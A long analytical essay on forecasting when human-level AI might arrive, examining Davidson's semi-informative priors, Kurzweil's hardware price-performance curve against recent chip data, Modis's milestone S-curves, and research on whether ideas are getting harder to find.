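The rate in the example is invented. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to find a defensible rate for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means roughly human-level AI that costs no more than a person doing the same work. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much work and computing went into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do.

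He starts with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 20 percent. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten, which is too high given the usual record of ambitious research projects.

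So Davidson replaces Laplace's 1/2 with a smaller first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson mostly sets it to 1. When v = 1, the chance of success within the next T trials is T / (N − 1 + n + T), so the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is 50%.

Davidson chooses N by comparing AGI with other goals. He lists 11 major advances by scientists and engineers, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because he picked successes, he discounts the list heavily and arrives at 1/300, which implies a 25 percent chance within a century of effort. Notable mathematical conjectures give a rate of about 1/170 a year. Those are his best data, but he considers them the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He settles on a range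 from 1/1000 to 1/100. The table's 2045 column extends his calculation by nine years.

| First-trial probability | Basis | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Laplace's rule | 20% | 28% |
| 1/50 | Optimistic reading of past technologies | 12% | 18% |
| 1/100 | Top of Davidson's range | 9% | 13% |
| 1/300 | Davidson's central value | 4% | 6% |
| 1/1000 | Bottom of his range | 1.5% | 2% |

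Decades of failure reduce the estimated chance of AGI less than one might expect. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. To get a very low figure, a sceptic must have believed from the start that AGI would take many centuries. AI's record of disappointment is good evidence that AGI is not an easy problem, but we can't tell much from it about whether the problem is hard or very hard.

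In another version, Davidson counts each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial, instead of each calendar year. If that total grows exponentially, the number of trials per year stays constant, so this version allows for diminishing returns. The estimate rises because AI research seems to have grown unusually fast. Based on the number of published papers, Davidson puts its growth at 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research as a whole between 1930 and 2014. His central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8 percent, and continuing the formula to 2045 gives about 12 percent.

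A third version counts each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system as one attempt. The central estimate for 2036 is then 15 percent. Davidson needs forecasts of computing prices and spending for this version, and his assumptions for the most expensive system of 2036 range from 100 million to 100 billion dollars. He doesn't rely on a trend in AI's abilities, but he does rely on the falling price of computing, as Kurzweil does. Kurzweil uses it to estimate when machines will reach a threshold, while Davidson uses it to estimate how many attempts will be made at a target whose distance nobody knows.

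Davidson gives the three versions equal initial weight, sets aside 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then shifts weight away from the versions under which AGI should probably have come already. This gives about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and about a 20 percent chance by 2100. If he also counts the years through 2025 as failures, the central figure for 2036 falls to 4.6 percent. On this evidence alone, human-level AI is unlikely but plausible by 2045, and very unlikely by 2029. Davidson means the figures as a starting point, to be raised or lowered by what people know about actual AI systems, which many forecasters consider the most important evidence.

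### Missing steps, linked discoveries and comparable cases

Neither model determines how many breakthroughs are missing. In the Poisson example, the forecaster has to supply that number, and one who is unsure can only average over the possibilities. Equal weight on one, three, five and ten breakthroughs missing in 2011 gives about a 47 percent chance by 2045. This moderate figure averages cases that range from near certainty to near impossibility, and different weights could give almost any other answer.

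Davidson tries to do without the number. He tests versions in which AGI consists of several parts, each with its own unknown difficulty, and keeps the overall chance of success in the first century the same. Going from one part to two raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and a hundred parts raise it to 6.9. The estimate rises because needing many parts makes success in the early years very unlikely, so more of the fixed overall chance has to come from later decades. Davidson also assumes only that at least one part was missing in 2020. If several independent parts were known to be missing, the estimate could fall sharply, but knowing that would require the kind of evidence about AI that Davidson set out to exclude.

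Discoveries also depend on one another. One may open the way to the next or make another unnecessary, and a whole field can have good and bad decades. Suppose a coin toss decides whether breakthroughs come at a rate of 1.5 or 0.5 per decade for the entire period from 2011 to 2045. The average is still one per decade, but the chance of at least three drops from 66 to 56 percent, while the chance of at least ten rises from 0.3 to nearly 2 percent. Such dependence makes both confident optimism and confident pessimism harder to justify. Davidson's versions with several parts assume independence, meaning that quick success with one part is no reason to expect quick success with the rest. He calls this assumption "fairly unrealistic".

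The choice of comparison is probably the weakest point. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, commented that the same starting estimate should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Few people would forecast all of these with equal confidence. Davidson anticipated the problem. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies at once, a high first-trial probability for each implies more revolutions per decade than anyone expects, so he keeps this probability below about 1/100. He puts little trust in the exact number.

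In a comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the method, another reader called the method "useless" because a "first trial" of AGI research is not a clear-cut event. This goes too far, because Davidson derives the first-trial probability from judgements about the chance of success over longer periods, such as fifty or a hundred years. It therefore hardly matters whether a trial lasts a month or a year. Those judgements are still guesses, as he admits, and they account for most of the spread between 1 and 18 percent.

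### Rutherford, Szilard and the stories people remember

The best-known argument for taking early breakthroughs seriously comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech the next day. He went for a walk and thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits a nucleus releases more neutrons, which hit further nuclei.

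Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) to warn anyone who is sure that general AI is impossible or very far off. Human Journey's page on the book quotes his conclusion that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy". The story does show that a breakthrough can come early even when a leading expert is confident it won't. Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, and the missing idea came within about a day.

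But Szilard did not know which element, if any, would sustain a chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for uranium fission in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. Getting from "moonshine" to a working reactor took nine years and at least one more major discovery. That is still remarkably fast, but a forecaster counting the missing breakthroughs the day after Szilard's walk would have found at least one.

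Yudkowsky generalized from such cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), arguing that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who will build them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky claimed that people should expect no clear signal before AGI arrives, so the absence of one is weak evidence that there is plenty of time. He did not infer that AGI was close. In a discussion of the essay on the website MetaFilter that October, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive.

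That objection points to a selection problem. Rutherford and Wright are famous because events contradicted them so quickly. To learn from their mistakes, a forecaster would need to know how often a technology arrives within five years when experts call it decades away. Their stories don't provide that frequency, because people find such stories by starting with technologies that arrived and looking back for experts who had doubted them.

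Even perfectly calibrated experts would supply plenty of such stories. If a hundred goals each have a constant hazard rate of one success per fifty years, experts can truthfully say that the average wait is fifty years. About ten of the goals will still be reached within five years, and each will leave behind a quotation that looks foolish. About fourteen will remain out of reach after a century, but no single event will draw attention to the experts having been too hopeful about them.

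Fusion power is a good candidate for that second group. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that a way to release fusion energy under control would be found within two decades. Seventy years later no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid. Fission and fusion belong to the same science, and both attracted some of its best people, yet Rutherford was far too pessimistic about fission and Bhabha was far too optimistic about fusion. Choosing either as the model for AI assumes an answer to whether its breakthroughs will come sooner or later than experts predict.

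### How often technology jumps

A better test is to list technologies first and then count the surprises. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) collected historical data on 38 trends, from the span of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

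In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that 32 percent of the trends contained at least one jump worth a hundred years or more of progress that clearly broke with a well-established pattern. Grace traced these large jumps to ten events. Nuclear weapons were one of the biggest, worth about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. Such jumps are rare, though, at about 0.001 per trend per year. At that rate, the chance that a given trend makes a large jump between 2011 and 2045 is about 3 percent.

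Even that is probably too high, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A reply to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a rival attempt to estimate the base rate, described a related bias. A broad category such as robotics counts as discontinuous if any one of its many technologies jumps, so the share of categories with a jump overstates the chance for any particular technology. AI Impacts knows of no compelling argument for putting the chance of a large jump in AI above the "extremely low base rate", but treats the question as open.

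How often large jumps appear also depends on what is measured. Large jumps, including the less clear-cut ones, appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked something closer to the product's purpose. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though the evidence is thin. The rating of the best chess program had no jump worth more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. Ability across all cognitive work is much closer to a purpose than to a single feature, which is some reason to expect gradual progress, though six trends are a small sample.

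Breakthroughs can be common even when sudden jumps in a trend are rare. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, yet AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American deaths from the disease equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves requires breakthroughs of this kind, so his forecast can hold even if it depends on many unpredictable ideas, provided that the curve he extends measures progress towards human-level AI.

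## Historical growth curves and how well they extrapolate

Kurzweil fitted his price-performance formula to the machines of the twentieth century, and a further quarter of a century of hardware now exists to check it against. For 2025 the formula gives

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^1.25 − 11.00) ≈ 10^16.7

or about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for 1,000 dollars. For 2026 it gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷, because at this point on the curve price-performance should be doubling every eleven months.

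### What 1,000 dollars buys

How real hardware compares with Kurzweil's projections depends on what counts as a calculation. Computers store each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, and an AI chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) shows 32-bit performance, which understates what AI developers get because they mostly train their systems with shorter numbers. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil says his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple operation performed at one connection of a neural network, a program loosely modelled on linked neurons. He thought such operations were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, so the fairer comparison uses shorter numbers.

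Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and its inputs, avoids choosing a number format by counting bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the bits in each number. It adds up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides by what buyers paid. In 2025 dollars, the average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, $1,000 therefore bought 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. For earlier years, Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* plots Epoch's 32-bit figures for graphics cards, the chips most AI systems came to run on.

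| Hardware | Operations per second for 1,000 dollars | Kurzweil's formula for that year | Real figure against formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best graphics card, 2008, 32-bit | 5 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ | Slightly ahead |
| Best graphics card, 2022, 32-bit | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1/100 |
| Average AI chip, late 2025, 16-bit | 9 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1/570 |
| Average AI chip, late 2025, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1/290 |
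| Average AI chip, late 2025, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1/140 |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1/110 |

Kurzweil used older dollars that each bought nearly twice as much, so correcting for inflation would almost halve the shortfalls for 2025, but they would still be large. But the formula's projection passed the 8-bit figure in 2017, so a 290-fold shortfall amounts to a delay of about eight years.

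Price-performance fell behind the formula after 2008. Between then and 2022, the best graphics card improved about a hundredfold, doubling every 2.1 years, while the formula gave a doubling every year. Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025 is 49 percent growth a year, a doubling every 1.7 years. That estimate comes from only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven, nearly flat until mid-2024 and then fast as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Still, the whole 90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent a year, is below the 118 percent that the formula gives for 2025. Price-performance has kept growing exponentially, but not double-exponentially as the formula predicted.

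These prices cover only the chips, not electricity, cooling or the rest of the computer. The prices of Nvidia's chips also include its high profit margin, whereas Epoch values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which makes them look like better value. If Nvidia's margin fell, price-performance would improve without any technical progress. None of this could account for a factor of a hundred.

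The shortfall from Kurzweil's growth formula only slightly weakens his forecast for the first threshold, matching one human brain. The formula predicted that by 2023, 1,000 dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the amount he allows for one brain. At late-2025 prices, that capacity costs about 57,000 dollars at 8-bit precision. For his lowest estimate of the brain's capacity, 10¹⁴, the price had already fallen below 600 dollars. His 2001 forecast for supercomputers was closer. He expected one to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and the Sequoia machine in California did so in 2012, using longer, 64-bit numbers.

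The 2045 figure is much further from the current trend. If price-performance grows by 49 percent a year from late 2025, 1,000 dollars will buy about 3 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second in 2045, compared with 10²⁶ in Kurzweil's main text. A trillion dollars would then buy roughly three times the computing capacity of all human brains, instead of a billion times. The growth rates at the ends of Epoch's interval give 0.6 and 27 times.

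Higher spending can make up only part of this. According to Epoch's figures, quarterly spending on AI chips grew about sixteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, and price-performance improved 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew fortyfold. If both trends continued, the chips bought in a year would match the computing power of all human brains in about 2031, in line with Kurzweil's prediction of the early 2030s. But buyers would by then be spending about $80 trillion a year on chips, well over half of current world economic output.

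### How large an error to expect

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), by Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means using only the data up to some past year to predict what came next. The data covered cost and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. The most accurate formula was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of the total number of units ever made. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind because production tended to grow exponentially. Forecast errors grew fairly regularly over time, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 for each year ahead.

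In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond turned this regularity into a formula. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, a forecast t years ahead from m years of data has an error variance of

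K² (t + t²/m)

In the model that Farmer and Lafond tested, forecast errors come from future shocks and from the forecaster's imperfect estimate of the drift, or average trend. The error from misjudging the drift grows in proportion to the forecast horizon. They tested the model on 53 technologies, with forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Once they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors had roughly the spread the model predicted.

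For a forty-year forecast from a century of data, with K = 0.2 in natural logarithms, the variance is 0.04 × (40 + 16) = 2.24. Its square root is about 1.5, and e^1.5 is about 4.5, so the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of four or five in either direction. For a technology that doubles every year, that error amounts to only about two years of growth. With twenty years of data instead of a century, the factor is about nine.

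The formula holds only if the drift stays constant, but Kurzweil's curve assumes that it rises, so this result supports his method less than it seems to. For a 25-year forecast, the same values of K and m give a typical error of a factor of three. Kurzweil's formula also yields two simpler forecasts for 2025 that start from the same value for 2000, about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000.

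| Assumption about growth after 2000 | Forecast for 2025 | Compared with the 8-bit average |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps accelerating, as in Kurzweil's formula | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 290 times too high |
| Stays at the formula's rate for 2000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 25 times too high |
| Returns to the average rate of 1900 to 2000 | 10¹³ | 18 times too low |

All three errors are well beyond a factor of three. The value of K is only an illustration, and a larger one would make the two constant rates look less bad, but their forecasts would still differ by a factor of more than 400. A forecaster in 2000 could have chosen either rate from the same data. Over several decades, the most important uncertainty is therefore which rate will persist, and the variance formula leaves that out.

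The technologies in the two hindcasting studies were also a favourable sample. They were successful enough for somebody to record their costs for years, and Farmer and Lafond left out 13 others because the data showed no significant improvement. Somebody choosing a young technology today does not know whether it will qualify for such a sample.

### Replacing an exhausted paradigm

Allen and Greaves objected that laws of this kind "work until they don't". Kurzweil answers that growth continues through a chain of S-curves, as a new paradigm, his word for a basic method such as the vacuum tube, replaces each exhausted one. The history of computing partly supports this answer. Four out of four replacements succeeded, so Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next one will succeed and a 5/7 chance that the next two both will. These odds are probably too high, since Kurzweil picked computing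 because its growth had continued.

Forecasts of an early end to this growth have also done badly. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints the economist John Quiggin's 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*. In that review, Quiggin pointed out that the industry's plans covered only two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. Graphics cards gained that much computing power per dollar between 2008 and 2022 alone, and they have improved since.

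Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, has a more principled objection. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that a chain of small S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. An S-curve of the standard type, the logistic, has the form

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Early on it is almost identical to an exponential. The two differ by 15 percent only when growth has reached about 13 percent of the ceiling, and by then just a sevenfold increase remains. A forecaster who waits for the data to reveal the bend will therefore see it late.

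But this also makes the ceiling very hard to estimate in advance, as Modis's own forecasts show. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise by less than a factor of eight and level off by the late 2020s. The newest processor in his data, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell, announced in 2024, has about 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon. Modis also thought internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. More than 90 percent of people in both places are now online.

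His most instructive example is American oil. Cumulative production had followed an S-curve closely for a century and seemed to be nearing its ceiling. Then drillers combined hydraulic fracturing with horizontal wells, and yearly output, which had been falling for decades, more than doubled to a record. A new method had raised the ceiling, much as Kurzweil's argument suggests, but no one in 1990 could have used the old curve or the idea of succession to predict that this would happen around 2010.

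Kurzweil listed three-dimensional silicon, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing as candidates to follow the flat chip. Much of the gain since then has come instead from running many simple operations in parallel on graphics chips and from using numbers with fewer bits. He was right that engineers would find ways to keep improving computers, but he did not foresee the main ones, and growth was slower than his formula required. Past replacements are some evidence that another will come, but not that it will keep growth at the old rate.

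Kurzweil accepts that a curve is not enough to support a forecast. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) says that anyone who extends an exponential must check that the paradigms to support it are available and will not saturate. This sensible rule makes the forecast a judgement about particular technologies rather than a trend. He could point to working prototypes for hardware, and he pointed to the reverse engineering of the brain for the software of intelligence.

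When applied to software, the succession argument assumes that a breakthrough will produce a new paradigm when the present one fails, which Allen and Greaves dispute. The evidence for this assumption comes from computing hardware, where each new paradigm continued a trend that people could already measure, and the old machines still worked while engineers developed the next. In 2005, nobody had a comparable data series for progress towards human-level AI, showing a single trend that continued as new methods replaced exhausted ones.

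### The milestones of evolution and technology

Kurzweil's second data set seems to fill this gap because it covers paradigm shifts of every kind. He plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer, with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that evolution and technology form one accelerating process.

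On such a line, the wait for the next event is a fixed fraction of the time left until the present. If the fraction is one half, events fall 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many just before today. The present is special only because the plot measures time back from it, so the same line drawn in 1900 would have shown events crowding towards 1900.

The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line beyond the last event, and Kelly cited the result in an essay. Kurzweil replied that the extension was "utterly invalid" because only a plot with an ordinary time axis can be extended in this way. He said the plot's only purpose was to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated, so even by his own account the milestones do not support the 2045 date.

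Other researchers have estimated the end point from the data. A least-squares fit to the milestones puts it in 2029. In that fit, the number of milestones per year is about two divided by the years remaining. That implies one milestone every five years in 2019, one every eighteen months in 2026 and two a year in 2028, with each milestone comparable to the invention of writing. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a reanalysis of the series, interprets the end point as a turning point after which change slows down.

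Even the apparent acceleration may come from how people choose the events. Suppose that important events have always happened at a steady rate, but that an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age. The typical gap between listed events is then proportional to their age, which produces Kurzweil's straight line without any acceleration in history. Critics accordingly accused him of choosing too many recent events.

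Kurzweil answered in the 2005 book with a plot of fifteen lists by different compilers, among them Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. All showed roughly the same line. This is a good defence against the charge that Kurzweil picked the events to suit himself, but a poor one against a bias shared by all the compilers, who lived in the twentieth century and knew more about recent times than about the Stone Age.

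The lists also contain less information about recent history than they appear to. Most came from a collection by Modis, whose *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) used thirteen lists, of which only Sagan's and his own dealt with the twentieth century. The museum's list ends with Columbus, and the Britannica list ends with the arrival of modern humans. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, which made his most recent dates imprecise. The steepest part of the acceleration therefore depends largely on Modis's own list, which he drew up partly because the others stopped too early.

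Modis grouped the 302 dates into 28 milestones and tried to measure how much each had added to the complexity of the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, then

added complexity = constant / time to the next milestone

and a shorter gap means a bigger step. He then fitted two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic. The logistic fitted better, and its peak fell around 1990, which would mean that change was already about to slow down.

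Modis reports confidence levels of 70 percent for the logistic and 30 percent for the exponential. These come from a chi-square test of how well each curve matches the data, so they are not the odds that each is true, and 30 percent is no reason to reject the exponential. The logistic fits noticeably better, though it has one extra parameter. But its peak comes at milestone 27.9 out of 28, so the evidence for a bend lies in the last few points, and Modis calls the error bars he assigned to them arbitrary. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes the same milestones as compatible with either half an S-curve or the approach to a singularity.

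The exponential and logistic curves made very different predictions. The exponential had all future milestones arriving by 2026, which Modis thought absurd. The logistic put the next three around 2038, 2083 and 2152. In a 2020 update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counted from the last milestone in 1995 instead. The exponential then implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. The logistic implied one around 2033.

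Five years later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) concluded that the milestone had come early. He counts AI as an event on a par with the internet and dates it to 2023, ten years before the logistic forecast and fifteen after the exponential one. The new study covers only human history, with 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. Modis got 25 of its 128 dates from ChatGPT and then checked them. He forecasts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

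In Modis's revised list, the gaps between the last five milestones are about 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, still shrinking but more slowly than the exponential requires. The slowdown he announces is entirely in the future part of the curve. He counts AI as a milestone but not Facebook, which someone once urged him to include, and later generations may disagree about which matters more. He once wrote that fading memories could explain the whole exponential pattern. He now replies that people rarely forget events of the highest rank, and that the six milestones since the Renaissance largely determine the fit. Six points whose dates and ranking depend on opinion are too few to distinguish a slowdown from a singularity.

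### What more computation achieves

Computing price-performance is much better evidence, because people can measure it. But Kurzweil's forecast also depends on how much intelligence additional computation produces. Computer scientist Ed Felten argued in 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that additional computation usually brings sharply diminishing returns in intelligence. He estimated that computing power had grown about ten billion times over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence.

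Felten's main example is chess. Players have Elo ratings, which measure skill by results, so that somebody rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64 percent. The best programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing better machines is similar, an AI that improves itself need not cause an explosion. Felten supposes that intelligence I grows in proportion to its own logarithm:

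dI/dt = c log I

Then I grows roughly as t log t, which is only slightly faster than a straight line and far slower than the exponential in Kurzweil's model. Felten thinks diminishing returns are plausible in machine design but does not claim to have shown that they occur.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and a straight line in Elo is an exponential in odds. Nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence in general. Chess programs overtook the best human players despite their linear progress in Elo, so diminishing returns do not rule out human-level or even superhuman AI. They do undermine Kurzweil's last step, which treats a billion times the computation as a billion times the intelligence. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, and if each doubling adds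 the same amount of skill, the total gain is only thirty times the gain from one doubling.

Quiggin observes that rapid progress in computing had not spread to transport. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia, as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day, although he could have downloaded many other books in minutes. Americans were also spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier.

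Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, argues that whether rapid growth in computing spreads to the wider economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by one percent. This elasticity has been close to one for decades. When the price halved, people bought about twice as much, so information technology kept a roughly constant share of the economy. If that continues, AI will transform some fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. If the elasticity is well above one, computing could come to dominate the economy. Quiggin finds the first outcome somewhat more plausible but says that nobody can be sure.

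Epoch's data show that spending on chips grew far faster than prices fell between 2023 and 2025. This would suggest an elasticity of demand well above one if cheaper computing alone drove the increase, but buyers were also responding to new AI products and hopes of future revenue. The data cannot separate these effects.

The hardware curve has failed as a basis for Kurzweil's billionfold figure in 2045, but it is still useful for predicting when computing on the scale of a human brain will become affordable. Forecasters can replace the assumed growth rate with a measured one and adjust the date. At 49 percent a year, 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second will cost 1,000 dollars around 2036. Forecasts of the step from computation to intelligence are less reliable because there is no measured rate to correct them. By Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025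 had the computing capacity of about a million people, but whether they could do the work of even one person depended on the software.

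## Brain research and the rising cost of discovery

Allen and Greaves expected the complexity brake to slow the search for that software, but they did not say by how much. Economists have measured something close to it in other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

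Research productivity is the percentage by which a technology improves in a year, divided by the number of people working on it. The study counts those people by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so an expensive machine counts as several researchers.

The best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to 2014. By the end, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so each researcher's productivity fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 percent a year. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues measure technology by total factor productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labor and capital. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor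 of 41, halving about every 13 years. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, attributes the fame of Bloom and colleagues' paper to how many different fields show the same pattern.

### Harder ideas and steady growth

A fall in research productivity is compatible with steady exponential progress. If the number of researchers grows by 7 percent a year and the productivity of each falls by 7 percent, the technology keeps improving at roughly the same percentage rate. Kurzweil's supporters can cite the study as evidence of four decades of unbroken exponential growth in chips, though his critics can reply that this growth took an 18-fold increase in effort.

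The study is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's double exponential. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to the resources society puts into computing. Eighteen times as many researchers should therefore have made chips improve about 18 times as fast, but the pace hardly changed.

Bloom and colleagues also estimate how steeply the difficulty rises. Let A be the level of the technology and S the research effort. Leaving out a constant,

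(dA/dt) / A = S / A^β

If S grows at a steady rate n, A eventually grows at the rate n/β. The estimated β is about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the economy. Effort that grows by 1 percent a year therefore sustains growth of 5 percent a year in chips, but only a third of a percent in the economy.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. By the same formula, the effort needed for one more unit of A is proportional to A^(β − 1). For chips, this effort falls as A rises, so adding another million transistors became easier even as the next doubling became harder. For the economy, it rises with roughly the square of A. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, considers this choice of metric central to the dispute over the study. Percentages are the right measure for Kurzweil's hardware forecast, since he extrapolates doublings. They are less suitable for brain research,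 because understanding a brain is a finite task, so the effort needed for each further piece of knowledge matters more.

Steady growth also requires a growing number of researchers. The formula implies that if the number of chip researchers had stopped growing, the growth rate would have halved within about fifteen years.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that firms were getting more patents for each unit of research. The link between patents and firms' productivity growth stayed fairly steady, which suggests that patents had not become less significant. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for declined. If the findings hold up, the economy-wide factor of 41 exaggerates how much harder inventing has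 become. The findings have less bearing on basic science, where much of the work never leads to a patent.

The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people get better at finding them. Growth has sped up over the long run, so on this view the second effect has usually outweighed the first, and the slowdown of the past fifty years is the exception. This is a reasonable reading of economic history, but it doesn't give a rate of progress for any particular science.

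The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a mechanism in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. Each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, so its members must study longer or specialize more narrowly. Jones found that the age at which American inventors obtained their first patent rose by more than half a year per decade, and that they switched fields less often and worked in larger teams. Allen and Greaves wrote something very similar about specialized knowledge. But this burden limits human careers, and a machine that could absorb a whole literature would not face it in the same form.

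### The dispute over disruptive papers

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk seemed to find the brake across all of science. They reported in Nature in 2023 that new papers and patents had become much less likely to displace earlier work. Their measure, the CD index, uses the citations that a paper collects in its first five years:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, and one that consolidates them scores close to −1. Across about 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field.

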